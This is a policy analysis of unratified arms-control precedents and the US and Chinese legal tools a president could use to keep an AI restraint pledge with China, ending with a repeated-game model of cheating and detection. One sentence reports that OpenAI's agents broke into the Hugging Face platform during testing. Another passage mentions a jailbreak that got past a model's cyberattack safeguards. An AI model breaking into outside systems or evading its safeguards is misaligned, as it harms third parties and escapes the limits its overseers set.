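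The pledge's effect is hard to determine. The security firm FireEye found in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen steeply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. Xi was reorganising the Chinese military at the time, and the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014. Either could explain much of the decline.

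By late 2018, during a trade war, American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the pledge. China denied this, and neither government formally renounced the pledge. There was no clear moment when the pledge failed, because theft for a company's benefit looks much like theft for an intelligence service until someone learns where the stolen files went.

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 had far better checks. Iran reached it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The text ran to well over a hundred pages, but nobody signed it. The State Department described it as political commitments, although a UN Security Council resolution endorsed it. Iran agreed, among other things, to hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and to enrich it only to 3.67 per cent, far below the level needed for a bomb. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. Inspectors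 from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored Iran with cameras, seals and regular visits, and repeatedly reported that it was within these limits.

The deal failed despite good verification. Trump had campaigned against it, and he withdrew the United States in May 2018 while inspectors were still reporting compliance. He objected to the terms, especially the dates on which limits would lapse and the lack of limits on missiles. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps it announced beforehand. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By November 2026 Washington and Tehran had settled into what *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) calls a frozen war of rival blockades.

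### New START: from treaty to one-sided promise

New START is the closest recent parallel to SALT II. It also set numerical limits on the long-range nuclear weapons of Washington and Moscow, and both governments kept observing the limits after their legal basis had weakened. Unlike SALT II, New START began as a ratified treaty. Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a total of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The United States met these limits in September 2017 and Russia in February 2018, according to *FACTBOX*, from the Russian state news agency TASS.

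Inspections were the first part of the treaty to lapse. They stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from reaching American sites. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the limits, WSOC-TV reported. For almost three years after that, Russia treated the limits as a voluntary commitment, even though the treaty had not yet expired.

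Both countries were at or near a limit in their last joint figures, for September 2022. Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The United States had 1,420 but was at the limit of 800 launchers and bombers. Neither could grow in every category without breaking a limit, so staying within them probably required some restraint from both.

The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin therefore offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did too. Trump at first spoke well of the idea but gave no formal answer. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires" (The Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). On 4 February the Russian foreign ministry said it considered both countries free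 of "any obligations or symmetrical declarations" under the treaty.

New START expired the next day. Trump called it a badly negotiated deal that was being "grossly violated", and said he wanted a new and better treaty. A week later, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits after all, "but only as long as the United States doesn't exceed the said limits". Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Trump declined Putin's proposal and cites analysts who think Russia wants to avoid the cost of an arms race while paying for a war.

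Carter and Brezhnev each made a promise in 1980, but only Moscow made one in 2026. Lavrov's condition depends on American actions, not on an American promise, so both countries could still stay within the limits as long as American forces did not exceed them. But because Washington has promised nothing, it can exceed the limits without breaking its word, and Moscow has no American commitment to cite.

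The main American objection was that the treaty left out China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who had complained about Russian short-range weapons, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate" and pointed to China's build-up. China has about 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030. It refuses to join talks on reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller, yet it urged the United States to respond positively to the Russian offer. SALT II did not face this difficulty because no third country had an arsenal near the size of the American or Soviet one. A similar objection seems likely in AI, where other countries and private firms could catch up with two governments that held back.

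#### The reported six-month understanding

Around the time New START expired, the news site Axios reported that Trump's negotiators, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, had reached a handshake understanding with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi. Neither country would exceed the treaty's limits for six months while they began to discuss a new treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discuss the report but doubt that the arrangement would constrain anyone.

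The understanding remains unconfirmed, and later Russian statements fit it badly. In July the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the United States had chosen an arms race. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026), which reported the remark, placed this choice after an American refusal to keep the central limits voluntarily. That would be an odd complaint during a mutual six-month pledge. On 5 August, exactly six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. If the understanding existed, it apparently did not lead to the talks it was meant to allow.

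#### Limits without definitions

Putin's offer covered the treaty's central numerical limits but not its definitions or inspections, and Lewis and Stein argue that this left both sides free to do much as they liked. Their example is the American submarine fleet. To comply with New START, the navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its fourteen submarines, apparently reversibly. If it reopened all 56 tubes and nothing else changed, the American total would rise from 800 launchers and bombers to 856.

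Russia never accepted that these tubes should be left out of the count. According to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), Russia claimed that the United States was 101 over the limit because it had wrongly excluded the 56 tubes, 41 converted bombers and a few other systems. While the treaty was working, the two sides could take such disputes to a joint commission and inspect the converted equipment. If they had only the numbers, each government would decide for itself what to count.

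Warheads are harder to count than launchers. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries, and both countries could load more onto the missiles they already have. Both still have satellites and intelligence services (TRT World, 2026), but they no longer exchange data. SALT II mostly avoided this problem by counting launchers.

#### The position in late 2026

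Russia and the United States made friendlier statements in the autumn but did not negotiate. Putin said on 1 October that he was ready to return to talks. On 16 October Trump said the United States was discussing nuclear reductions with Moscow and Beijing, according to Enikos' *Τραμπ* (2026). Four days later Ryabkov said there was no bilateral dialogue, only occasional meetings between senior officials at international events, according to Vedomosti.

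On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and they announced no arms-control talks. Putin remarked that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Ryabkov called the shared wording a possible starting point but saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, with the United States alone or with China as well (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*).

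By late November 2026 the limits had no legal force, and the only public promise to keep them was the conditional one Lavrov had made in February. Outsiders can't easily tell whether both arsenals were still within the limits, because the two governments no longer exchange the figures.

### The six cases compared

| Restraint | Promise | Form | How others checked | How long it held | What ended or strained it |
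|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test halt of 1958–61 | No nuclear tests during talks on a ban | Separate national statements | Seismographs and air sampling; no agreed system | 2 years 10 months | The Soviet Union openly resumed tests; the United States followed |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Withdraw or destroy most short-range nuclear weapons | Separate statements by presidents | No agreed checks | Largely carried out; partly in effect after 35 years | American doubts about Russia; a planned American naval missile |
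| Test moratoria since the 1990s | No nuclear test explosions | National moratoria, alongside a treaty not in force | International monitoring stations and national intelligence | 30 years, counted from China's last test | Russia's withdrawn ratification; Trump's 2025 order; accusations against China |
| Obama-Xi pledge, 2015 | No state hacking for commercial gain | Announcement by two leaders | American intelligence and private security firms | Two or three years, with a disputed effect | American accusations of renewed theft; trade war |
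| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief | Long unsigned text, endorsed by the UN Security Council | International inspectors on site | Under 3 years for the United States, about 4 for Iran | American withdrawal under a new president, then Iranian breaches |
| New START limits | 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all | Ratified treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023; a conditional Russian statement since February 2026 | Satellites and intelligence; no inspections since 2020 | Almost 3 years under suspension; uncertain since | Expiry; no American promise in return; China's build-up |

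### Patterns and their limits

Unratified restraint lasts when it requires states to give up little. The test moratoria protect an American lead in knowledge, and the weapons that Bush and Gorbachev gave up had lost most of their purpose. By contrast, the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, when it had new weapons it wanted to test. Iran is a partial exception because it gave up a lot under its limits and still kept to them, but it was receiving sanctions relief in return. It kept to them for a year after Trump left the deal, while it waited to see whether the Europeans could make up for the lost relief. A cap on AI training would probably resemble the Iranian case more than the test moratoria, since leading developers would have to give up something they want.

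The argument that promises last when they demand little becomes circular if the only evidence that a promise demanded little is that it lasted. The case for an American interest in the test moratoria largely avoids this problem, because it rests on the number of tests before 1992 and anyone could have made it at the time. It is much harder to estimate how much the hacking pledge required China to give up.

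Being able to verify compliance helped less than one might expect. The Iran deal had the closest inspection of the six and collapsed within three years, while the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had none and largely worked. Good checks can't keep a government in an agreement it no longer wants, but they can prevent disputes over whether it broke its promise. It was clear when the Soviet Union resumed testing and when Iran passed 300 kg of uranium, whereas the governments concerned still disagree about whether China broke the hacking pledge and whether Russia finished destroying its shells.

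A change of leader was decisive for Iran, and its effect is unusually clear for New START. In October 2020 Putin proposed to extend the treaty for a year without conditions, and Trump refused. Joe Biden agreed to a five-year extension within a week of taking office, though little besides the American president had changed in those three months. Yet the American test moratorium has survived six changes of president, and the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of the two states that made them. New leaders seem most likely to abandon a promise when they have already attacked it in public, as Trump had with the Iran deal.

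In both cases where a rival openly broke the restraint, the other side responded, but at very different speeds. The United States tested again within two weeks in 1961, while Iran waited about a year. Suspected cheating took longer to have an effect, as with SALT II. Tests by outsiders had surprisingly little effect on the testing halts. France exploded its first bomb during the first halt, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since 1996, but none of these tests led the main powers to resume at once. China's build-up affected New START much more, probably because it could change the balance that the limits were meant to protect.

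Six cases aren't enough to separate these causes. The longest-lasting promises required little sacrifice and also faced little pressure from new leaders, so either could explain their survival. The cases aren't independent, because Washington took part in all six and Moscow in five, and Trump contributed to the troubles of four. They are also famous, which biases the selection. Promises that two governments discussed and never made, or made and dropped within weeks, rarely enter such comparisons, so the success rate among these six can't be used to estimate the odds for a new one.

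These cases are more useful for refuting general claims. Thirty years without a nuclear test by any of the main powers disproves the claim that unratified restraint always collapses quickly, and the Iran deal disproves the claim that strong verification is sufficient to preserve an agreement. The evidence is even thinner for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because only the hacking pledge was a bargain between those two governments alone, and its breach was the hardest to prove.

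## What governments may promise and enforce without new legislation

A president who wants to restrain AI through an unratified promise needs legal authority both to make the promise to a foreign government and to carry it out at home. American law restricts making the promise less than one might expect. Carrying out such a promise was simple for missiles because the government owned them, but it is much harder for AI.

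### What a signature adds

Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules on treaties, sets out a signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's "object and purpose" before ratification.

This gave SALT II only weak support. The convention did not apply, because the United States never ratified it, the Soviet Union joined only in 1986, and it does not cover treaties that states concluded before joining. The two governments owed each other only what customary law (the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation) required. That duty is also much narrower than a duty to comply with the treaty. Several hundred extra missile launchers might have defeated the purpose of SALT II, but the 131st bomber hardly did, since the United States could have retired it again within weeks.

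Either side could also end the duty by announcing that it would not ratify. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty and never asked the Senate to approve it, so his lawyers could argue that the duty had lapsed years before he renounced the limits. After 31 December 1985, when the treaty would have expired even if ratified, it probably had no purpose left to protect.

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties might do more for an AI treaty that the United States and China signed but did not ratify. China is a party to the convention, and the United States accepts much of it as customary law. A breach would also be harder to undo. A government can dismantle a bomber, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can keep using it, and the developer keeps what it learned from the training run. One run far above an agreed cap could plausibly defeat the treaty's purpose at once.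 Either government could still leave easily. In 2002 the United States ended its duties as a signatory of the International Criminal Court's statute with a short letter to the United Nations.

### The American rule on limiting armaments

A provision of a 1961 statute, now section 2573(b) of title 22 of the US Code, restricts how the United States can commit to arms control. According to the official text in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, no action under the same chapter or "any other Act" may "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant manner unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes further legislation. This rule helps explain why Richard Nixon asked Congress to approve the SALT I Interim Agreement by statute.

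The rule was stricter in the SALT years. Until 1994 it had no exception for limits without military significance, and it covered action under "any other law", not only under an Act. Carter and Reagan still kept to the SALT II ceilings without a treaty in force or a statute. Their position depended on the word "obligate" in the rule. The Carter administration had already relied on that word in September 1977, when the Interim Agreement was about to expire. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance declared that the United States intended to do nothing inconsistent with the agreement if Moscow showed similar restraint, and the administration treated his declaration as a statement of policy that created no obligation.

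The best reason to think that section 2573 does not cover a politically binding pledge is still that lawyers normally say a state is obligated when backing out would break the law. A president could also argue that he makes such pledges under his constitutional powers and not under any Act, and the 1994 change of wording makes that argument easier.

The opposing argument, that section 2573 also covers political pledges, draws on the same chapter of the code. A reporting provision, also published by govinfo, calls for an assessment of other nations' adherence to "obligations undertaken" in arms control "agreements or commitments", and names the Missile Technology Control Regime as an example. That regime is a political understanding among exporting countries with no binding text, so in at least one place Congress used "obligations" to include political promises. The purpose of section 2573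 supports the same reading. Congress wanted a say before the country limited its forces, and a political pledge not to build weapons bypasses Congress as effectively as a secret treaty would.

The narrower reading of "obligate" looks stronger, mainly because presidents of both parties acted on it under the stricter wording and nobody stopped them. But the reporting provision leaves some doubt about that reading, and so about any executive AI pledge that relies on it.

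A limit on civilian AI also raises the question of whether a model is an armament. Another section of the chapter lists programmes for "armaments" separately from those involving "technology with potential military application", which suggests that Congress did not regard every technology with military uses as an armament. On that reading, section 2573 would not cover a cap on commercial models, even a legally binding one.

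The government's own conduct has weakened this argument. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two commercial models under a regulation about military-intelligence uses. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that a flaw in one model's safeguards enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials who reasoned that way in June would struggle to tell Congress later that a cap on the same models did not limit American armaments. They could exempt military models from the cap, which would help with section 2573, but China would then have little reason to accept it.

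US courts are unlikely to settle what a president may promise or enforce without new legislation. In 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge by members of Congress to President Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan, without deciding whether he had needed their consent. Legislators who object to a pledge would do better to attach conditions to funding, as they tried to do with the SALT ceilings.

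### Reporting to Congress

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive to send Congress the international agreements it concludes without Senate approval. For fifty years the act did not cover non-binding documents, so an administration could avoid reporting a promise by making it politically rather than legally binding. Congress closed part of this gap in December 2022. Since September 2023 the secretary of state has had to report "qualifying non-binding instruments" to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees every month, with the text and legal authority for each, and to publish them within 120 days.

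A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. A written AI understanding with China would easily qualify. But the act exempts instruments that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies make under their own authorities, an exemption that might cover an arrangement on AI in military command systems. Two separate announcements, like Carter and Brezhnev's, might not count as an "instrument".

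The act gives Congress information but no veto. In practice, it would start the domestic debate over an AI pledge within weeks, and opponents would have the pledge's text and claimed legal basis.

### Chinese law on treaties and political documents

China's constitution lets the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decide whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. A 1990 law on treaty procedure lists those that must go to the committee, including political treaties, treaties on borders or extradition, treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any treaty whose parties have agreed to ratify it. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many other agreements, and ministries can conclude more routine ones themselves. A treaty limiting frontier AI would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee.

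China's 1990 law on concluding treaties applies to treaties, agreements and other documents of the same nature. It does not cover joint statements or political understandings, and China has no counterpart to the US Case-Zablocki Act that would require the government to send them to the legislature. The Communist Party leadership decides on them, and the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 puts it in charge of foreign affairs generally.

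Ratification is a much smaller obstacle in China than in the United States, because the Party that negotiates a treaty also controls the body that approves it. The Chinese government can still leave a treaty unapproved in the legislature when delay suits it, as it has done with the nuclear test-ban treaty for more than two decades. But Chinese leaders do not need an unratified agreement to avoid a hostile vote, and they may well take an American preference for one as a sign that the president cannot commit his own country.

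### Orders to private firms

Reagan could keep the United States under a SALT II ceiling by ordering the navy to retire submarines, but a president has no similar command over models that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google own. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A political promise to Beijing would not supply that authority, and even a binding treaty may not. In *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008, the court held that the president could not make Texas comply with an international court's judgment. The United States had a treaty duty to honour the judgment, but Congress had not passed a law to implement that duty.

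An order that limits what an AI company does must therefore rest on an existing statute. Congress wrote the likely candidates for other purposes.

#### Export controls

The US government has already used export controls to take frontier models off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the company needed permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use them. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

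The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that keep Fable from helping with cyberattacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious, saying the demonstration had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Two weeks later Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the company agreed to cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards" for later models.

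Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, with which it tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Such letters take effect without public consultation. The department uses them fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) considers it unprecedented to apply one to the mere use of a model.

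Export controls may not cover the use of Fable over the internet, because they apply only to exports. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein considers this rule a good fit for model weights, because whoever has the weights has the technology. But someone who uses Fable online never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a question and getting an answer is probably not a "release" of the underlying technology. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also excludes compiled software from the deemed-export rule, although a skilled person can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

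Commerce could reply that a model's answers also leak the technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein adds that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would also have to claim that the company's filters do not work. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law went that far.

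The June episode is unlikely to produce a court ruling. A customer sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for a court to decide the case.

For an agreement with China, the more important limit is that the letter affected use but not development, so Anthropic remained free under it to train a successor. A strict control on weights could slow training indirectly by forcing the company to shut out its foreign researchers, but an American firm that trains a model in an American data centre with American staff exports nothing. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a chip with a serial number.

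A president has the most authority over chips, and they give him something to offer Beijing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May, although none had shipped by then. On 16 November, Commerce issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A president could offer to relax or tighten such rules in return for Chinese restraint, and could keep that promise on his own. But Congress may remove this option. Members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

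#### Emergency powers, defence production and procurement

After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a US president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. As Harvard Law Review notes, the Treasury has already used it to stop the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

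IEEPA fits domestic training even less well, because it requires a foreign element. Some AI developers have foreign shareholders, and a government lawyer might argue that this is enough, but that would be a weak legal basis for a cap that companies could gain billions of dollars by overturning.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, allows the president to put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate scarce materials and collect information from industry. In October 2023, Joe Biden used the information power to order AI developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could revive such a requirement without Congress, so a promise to notify China of very large runs has a plausible basis in domestic law. Companies might object, however, that Congress meant the power for studying industrial capacity, not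 for permanent supervision.

Using the Defense Production Act to cap training would be a much bigger step. A president might try to allocate chips away from the largest runs, but the act lets the government control the general civilian market only for scarce materials that are essential to defence and that it can't otherwise obtain without serious disruption. The act is also designed to increase production for defence, while a cap would restrict production.

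The government can refuse to buy from companies that ignore its conditions. This requires no new law, but it matters only to a company that needs the business. In March 2026, the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). In the meantime, the company released its most capable models so far and reached a valuation of $965 billion.

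### Requests and voluntary accords

The executive gets further with voluntary requests. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter, Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government early access. Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) described this as up to a month of vetting before public release. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* says the 30 days come before the developer gives other partners access, which could happen before public release.

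The whole scheme is voluntary. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, notes that the text expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or permit. Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier draft in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against it, and said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Although the administration had hesitated over even voluntary tests, it imposed a licence requirement through the Anthropic letter within two weeks, so its stated policy was evidently a poor guide to what it would do when alarmed.

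Officials also got results without any order. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved. The company objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). It is hard to know how voluntary OpenAI's cooperation was, because a competitor had lost two models overnight two weeks earlier. Fear of a legally doubtful order may restrain companies for a while, but probably not for the years that an international limit would have to last.

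On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text has four parts. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a further line suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

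Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. The accord sets no common testing method and names no government auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

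The accord would do little to help a president keep a promise to China, because it does not limit what a company may build. The external audits come closest to being useful for this. If auditors reported to the government as well as to company boards, Washington would at least learn whether its own firms were within an agreed limit. As it stands, a president who relied on the accord would be basing one non-binding promise, to Beijing, on another, from companies that can withdraw whenever they like.

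### State laws

US states have gone further than the federal government in imposing compulsory rules. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027. These laws could give American officials information needed for a notification agreement, but they do not cap training or give anyone a general power to stop it.

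A president can't count on state AI laws either. The Trump administration opposes most state regulation of AI. It helped stop a bill in Utah, which it called "unfixable" in a letter (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would bar states from adding new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties. Its Democratic co-sponsor now wants to let stricter state rules stand.

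### Beijing's hold over its own firms

Chinese officials have more ways to stop a company, and they need less legal justification. Under rules in force since 2023, developers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before offering a service to the Chinese public. The rules exempt research and models not offered to the public, so on paper China has no general cap on training either. In practice the state can stop a company without such a rule. In 2020 it halted the payments company Ant Group's share offering two days before trading was due to begin, and in 2021 it removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores. It also influences bank lending, electricity supply and executives' careers, and many companies have internal Party committees.

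Xi could therefore probably impose a training limit faster than an American president could, but he would face difficulties of his own. Several leading Chinese developers publish their model weights, and Beijing cannot recall files that people around the world have already downloaded. Local governments want successful AI companies and may be slow to report violations. The state also runs laboratories and military programmes, which a limit on private firms would not cover.

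American restraint would be easier for a rival to observe and for a company to overturn. The Commerce Department's secret letter to Anthropic appeared in the press within four days, and a lawsuit followed a week later. Chinese companies rarely challenge the leadership in court, and Chinese newspapers do not publish its confidential instructions. Chinese restraint would probably be firmer once the leadership had decided on it, but outsiders, including the US government, would find it hard to tell whether the leadership had given the order or only made a public statement.

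### What a president could promise alone

A US president can keep a promise without new legislation when it concerns the government's own conduct or the sale of chips abroad. The president's authority weakens the closer a promise comes to what American companies build at home.

| Promise to China | Could a president keep it alone? | Domestic basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions | Yes | Command of the armed forces | A successor can reverse it |
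| Allow or refuse sales of advanced chips | Yes, for now | Export controls | Congress may ban the sales |
| Give notice of very large training runs | Probably | Defense Production Act | Companies could challenge lasting supervision |
| Keep the weights of dangerous models from going abroad | Probably | Export controls | The rules exempt widely published software |
| Test every frontier model before release | Only if all developers agree | June executive order | A developer can refuse |
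| Cap or pause training by private companies | No | None that clearly applies | Needs a statute |

Bills in Congress would fill parts of this gap. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. It would not apply to unreleased models, which a cap on training has to cover. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

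A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bill is still in committee. In its forecast *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

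Passing a statute is still easier than ratifying a treaty. Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026. If they all supported an AI treaty and every senator voted, it would also need 11 Republican votes. An ordinary bill would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that end debate. It would then need a majority in the House and the president's signature, which a president who had made the promise himself would presumably give.

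One such law could authorise the limit for the purposes of section 2573 and make it enforceable against American companies. The statute Congress passed on the SALT I Interim Agreement did not have to regulate companies, because none owned missiles. An AI statute would also need a way to lift the limit if China broke its promise. Reagan dropped the SALT II limits with a statement, but a statutory cap would bind American developers until Congress repealed it. Congress could avoid that by making the cap depend on a regular presidential finding that China was keeping its promise, though the president would then need some way to check.

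## Why rivals might keep a promise that no court enforces

No court can make a great power keep an arms treaty, even a ratified one. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it depends on the UN Security Council to enforce its judgments. After the court ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. China rejected an arbitration ruling on the South China Sea in 2016 and carried on as before. Given how few ways states have to enforce their bargains, the legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that they often choose forms of agreement that make their promises even less credible.

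A ratified treaty and a political pledge both last mainly because each government would rather keep the bargain than break it. Ratification matters only if it changes what a government gains by complying or what its rival believes about its intentions.

### When restraint pays

Game theorists study such bargains as repeated games, in which two players face the same choice again and again. Take one year as the period, and let numbers stand for how much a government values each outcome:

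- c is its yearly payoff when both sides hold back.
- t is its yearly payoff when it cheats and the other side, unaware, still holds back.
- p is its yearly payoff when both race openly.
- d is the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, a number between 0 and 1.
- L is the detection lag, the number of years between a violation and its discovery.

A government's payoff from cheating while its rival holds back (t) is larger than its payoff from mutual restraint (c), which is larger than its payoff from open racing (p), because racing is expensive and dangerous. Each government holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, then races permanently. Reagan's pledge not to undercut the SALT agreements was similarly conditional.

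A government that never cheats receives c every year. Because it gives each later year less weight, its total is

c + dc + d²c + … = c / (1 − d).

A cheater receives t for L years, until the other side finds out, and p in every year after that. Its total is

[t(1 − d^L) + p·d^L] / (1 − d).

Restraint holds if keeping the promise is worth at least as much as cheating. Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

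d^L ≥ (t − c) / (t − p).

On the right side, t − c is what a cheater gains each year before discovery, and t − p is how far its payoff falls afterwards. The left side is the weight a government gives today to a payoff L years away. A longer lag shrinks that weight, so the prospect of punishment deters cheating less.

The more a government can gain by cheating, the sooner cheating must be detected for restraint to survive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that d = 0.9, c = 3 and p = 1. If t = 5, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, and restraint survives a detection lag of up to 6.6 years. If t = 11, the right-hand side is 8/10, or 0.8, and the limit falls to 2.1 years. If t = 101, the limit is about ten weeks.

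A cheater keeps its advantage until the other side responds, so L should also include the delay between discovery and response. The Reagan administration exceeded a SALT II ceiling almost three years after reporting Soviet violations. That delay alone would be too long in the example with t = 11. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington usually avoids acting on violations in order to protect the negotiating process. That is too sweeping, since the United States resumed nuclear testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did in 1961. But the Soviet tests were open, and a government finds it much easier to respond to a breach that nobody denies.

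The weight d reflects both a government's patience and the chance that the other side will abandon the promise anyway, for instance after an election. If that chance is one in ten each year, and both sides race afterwards, d in the first example falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the tolerable lag halves from 6.6 years to 3.3.

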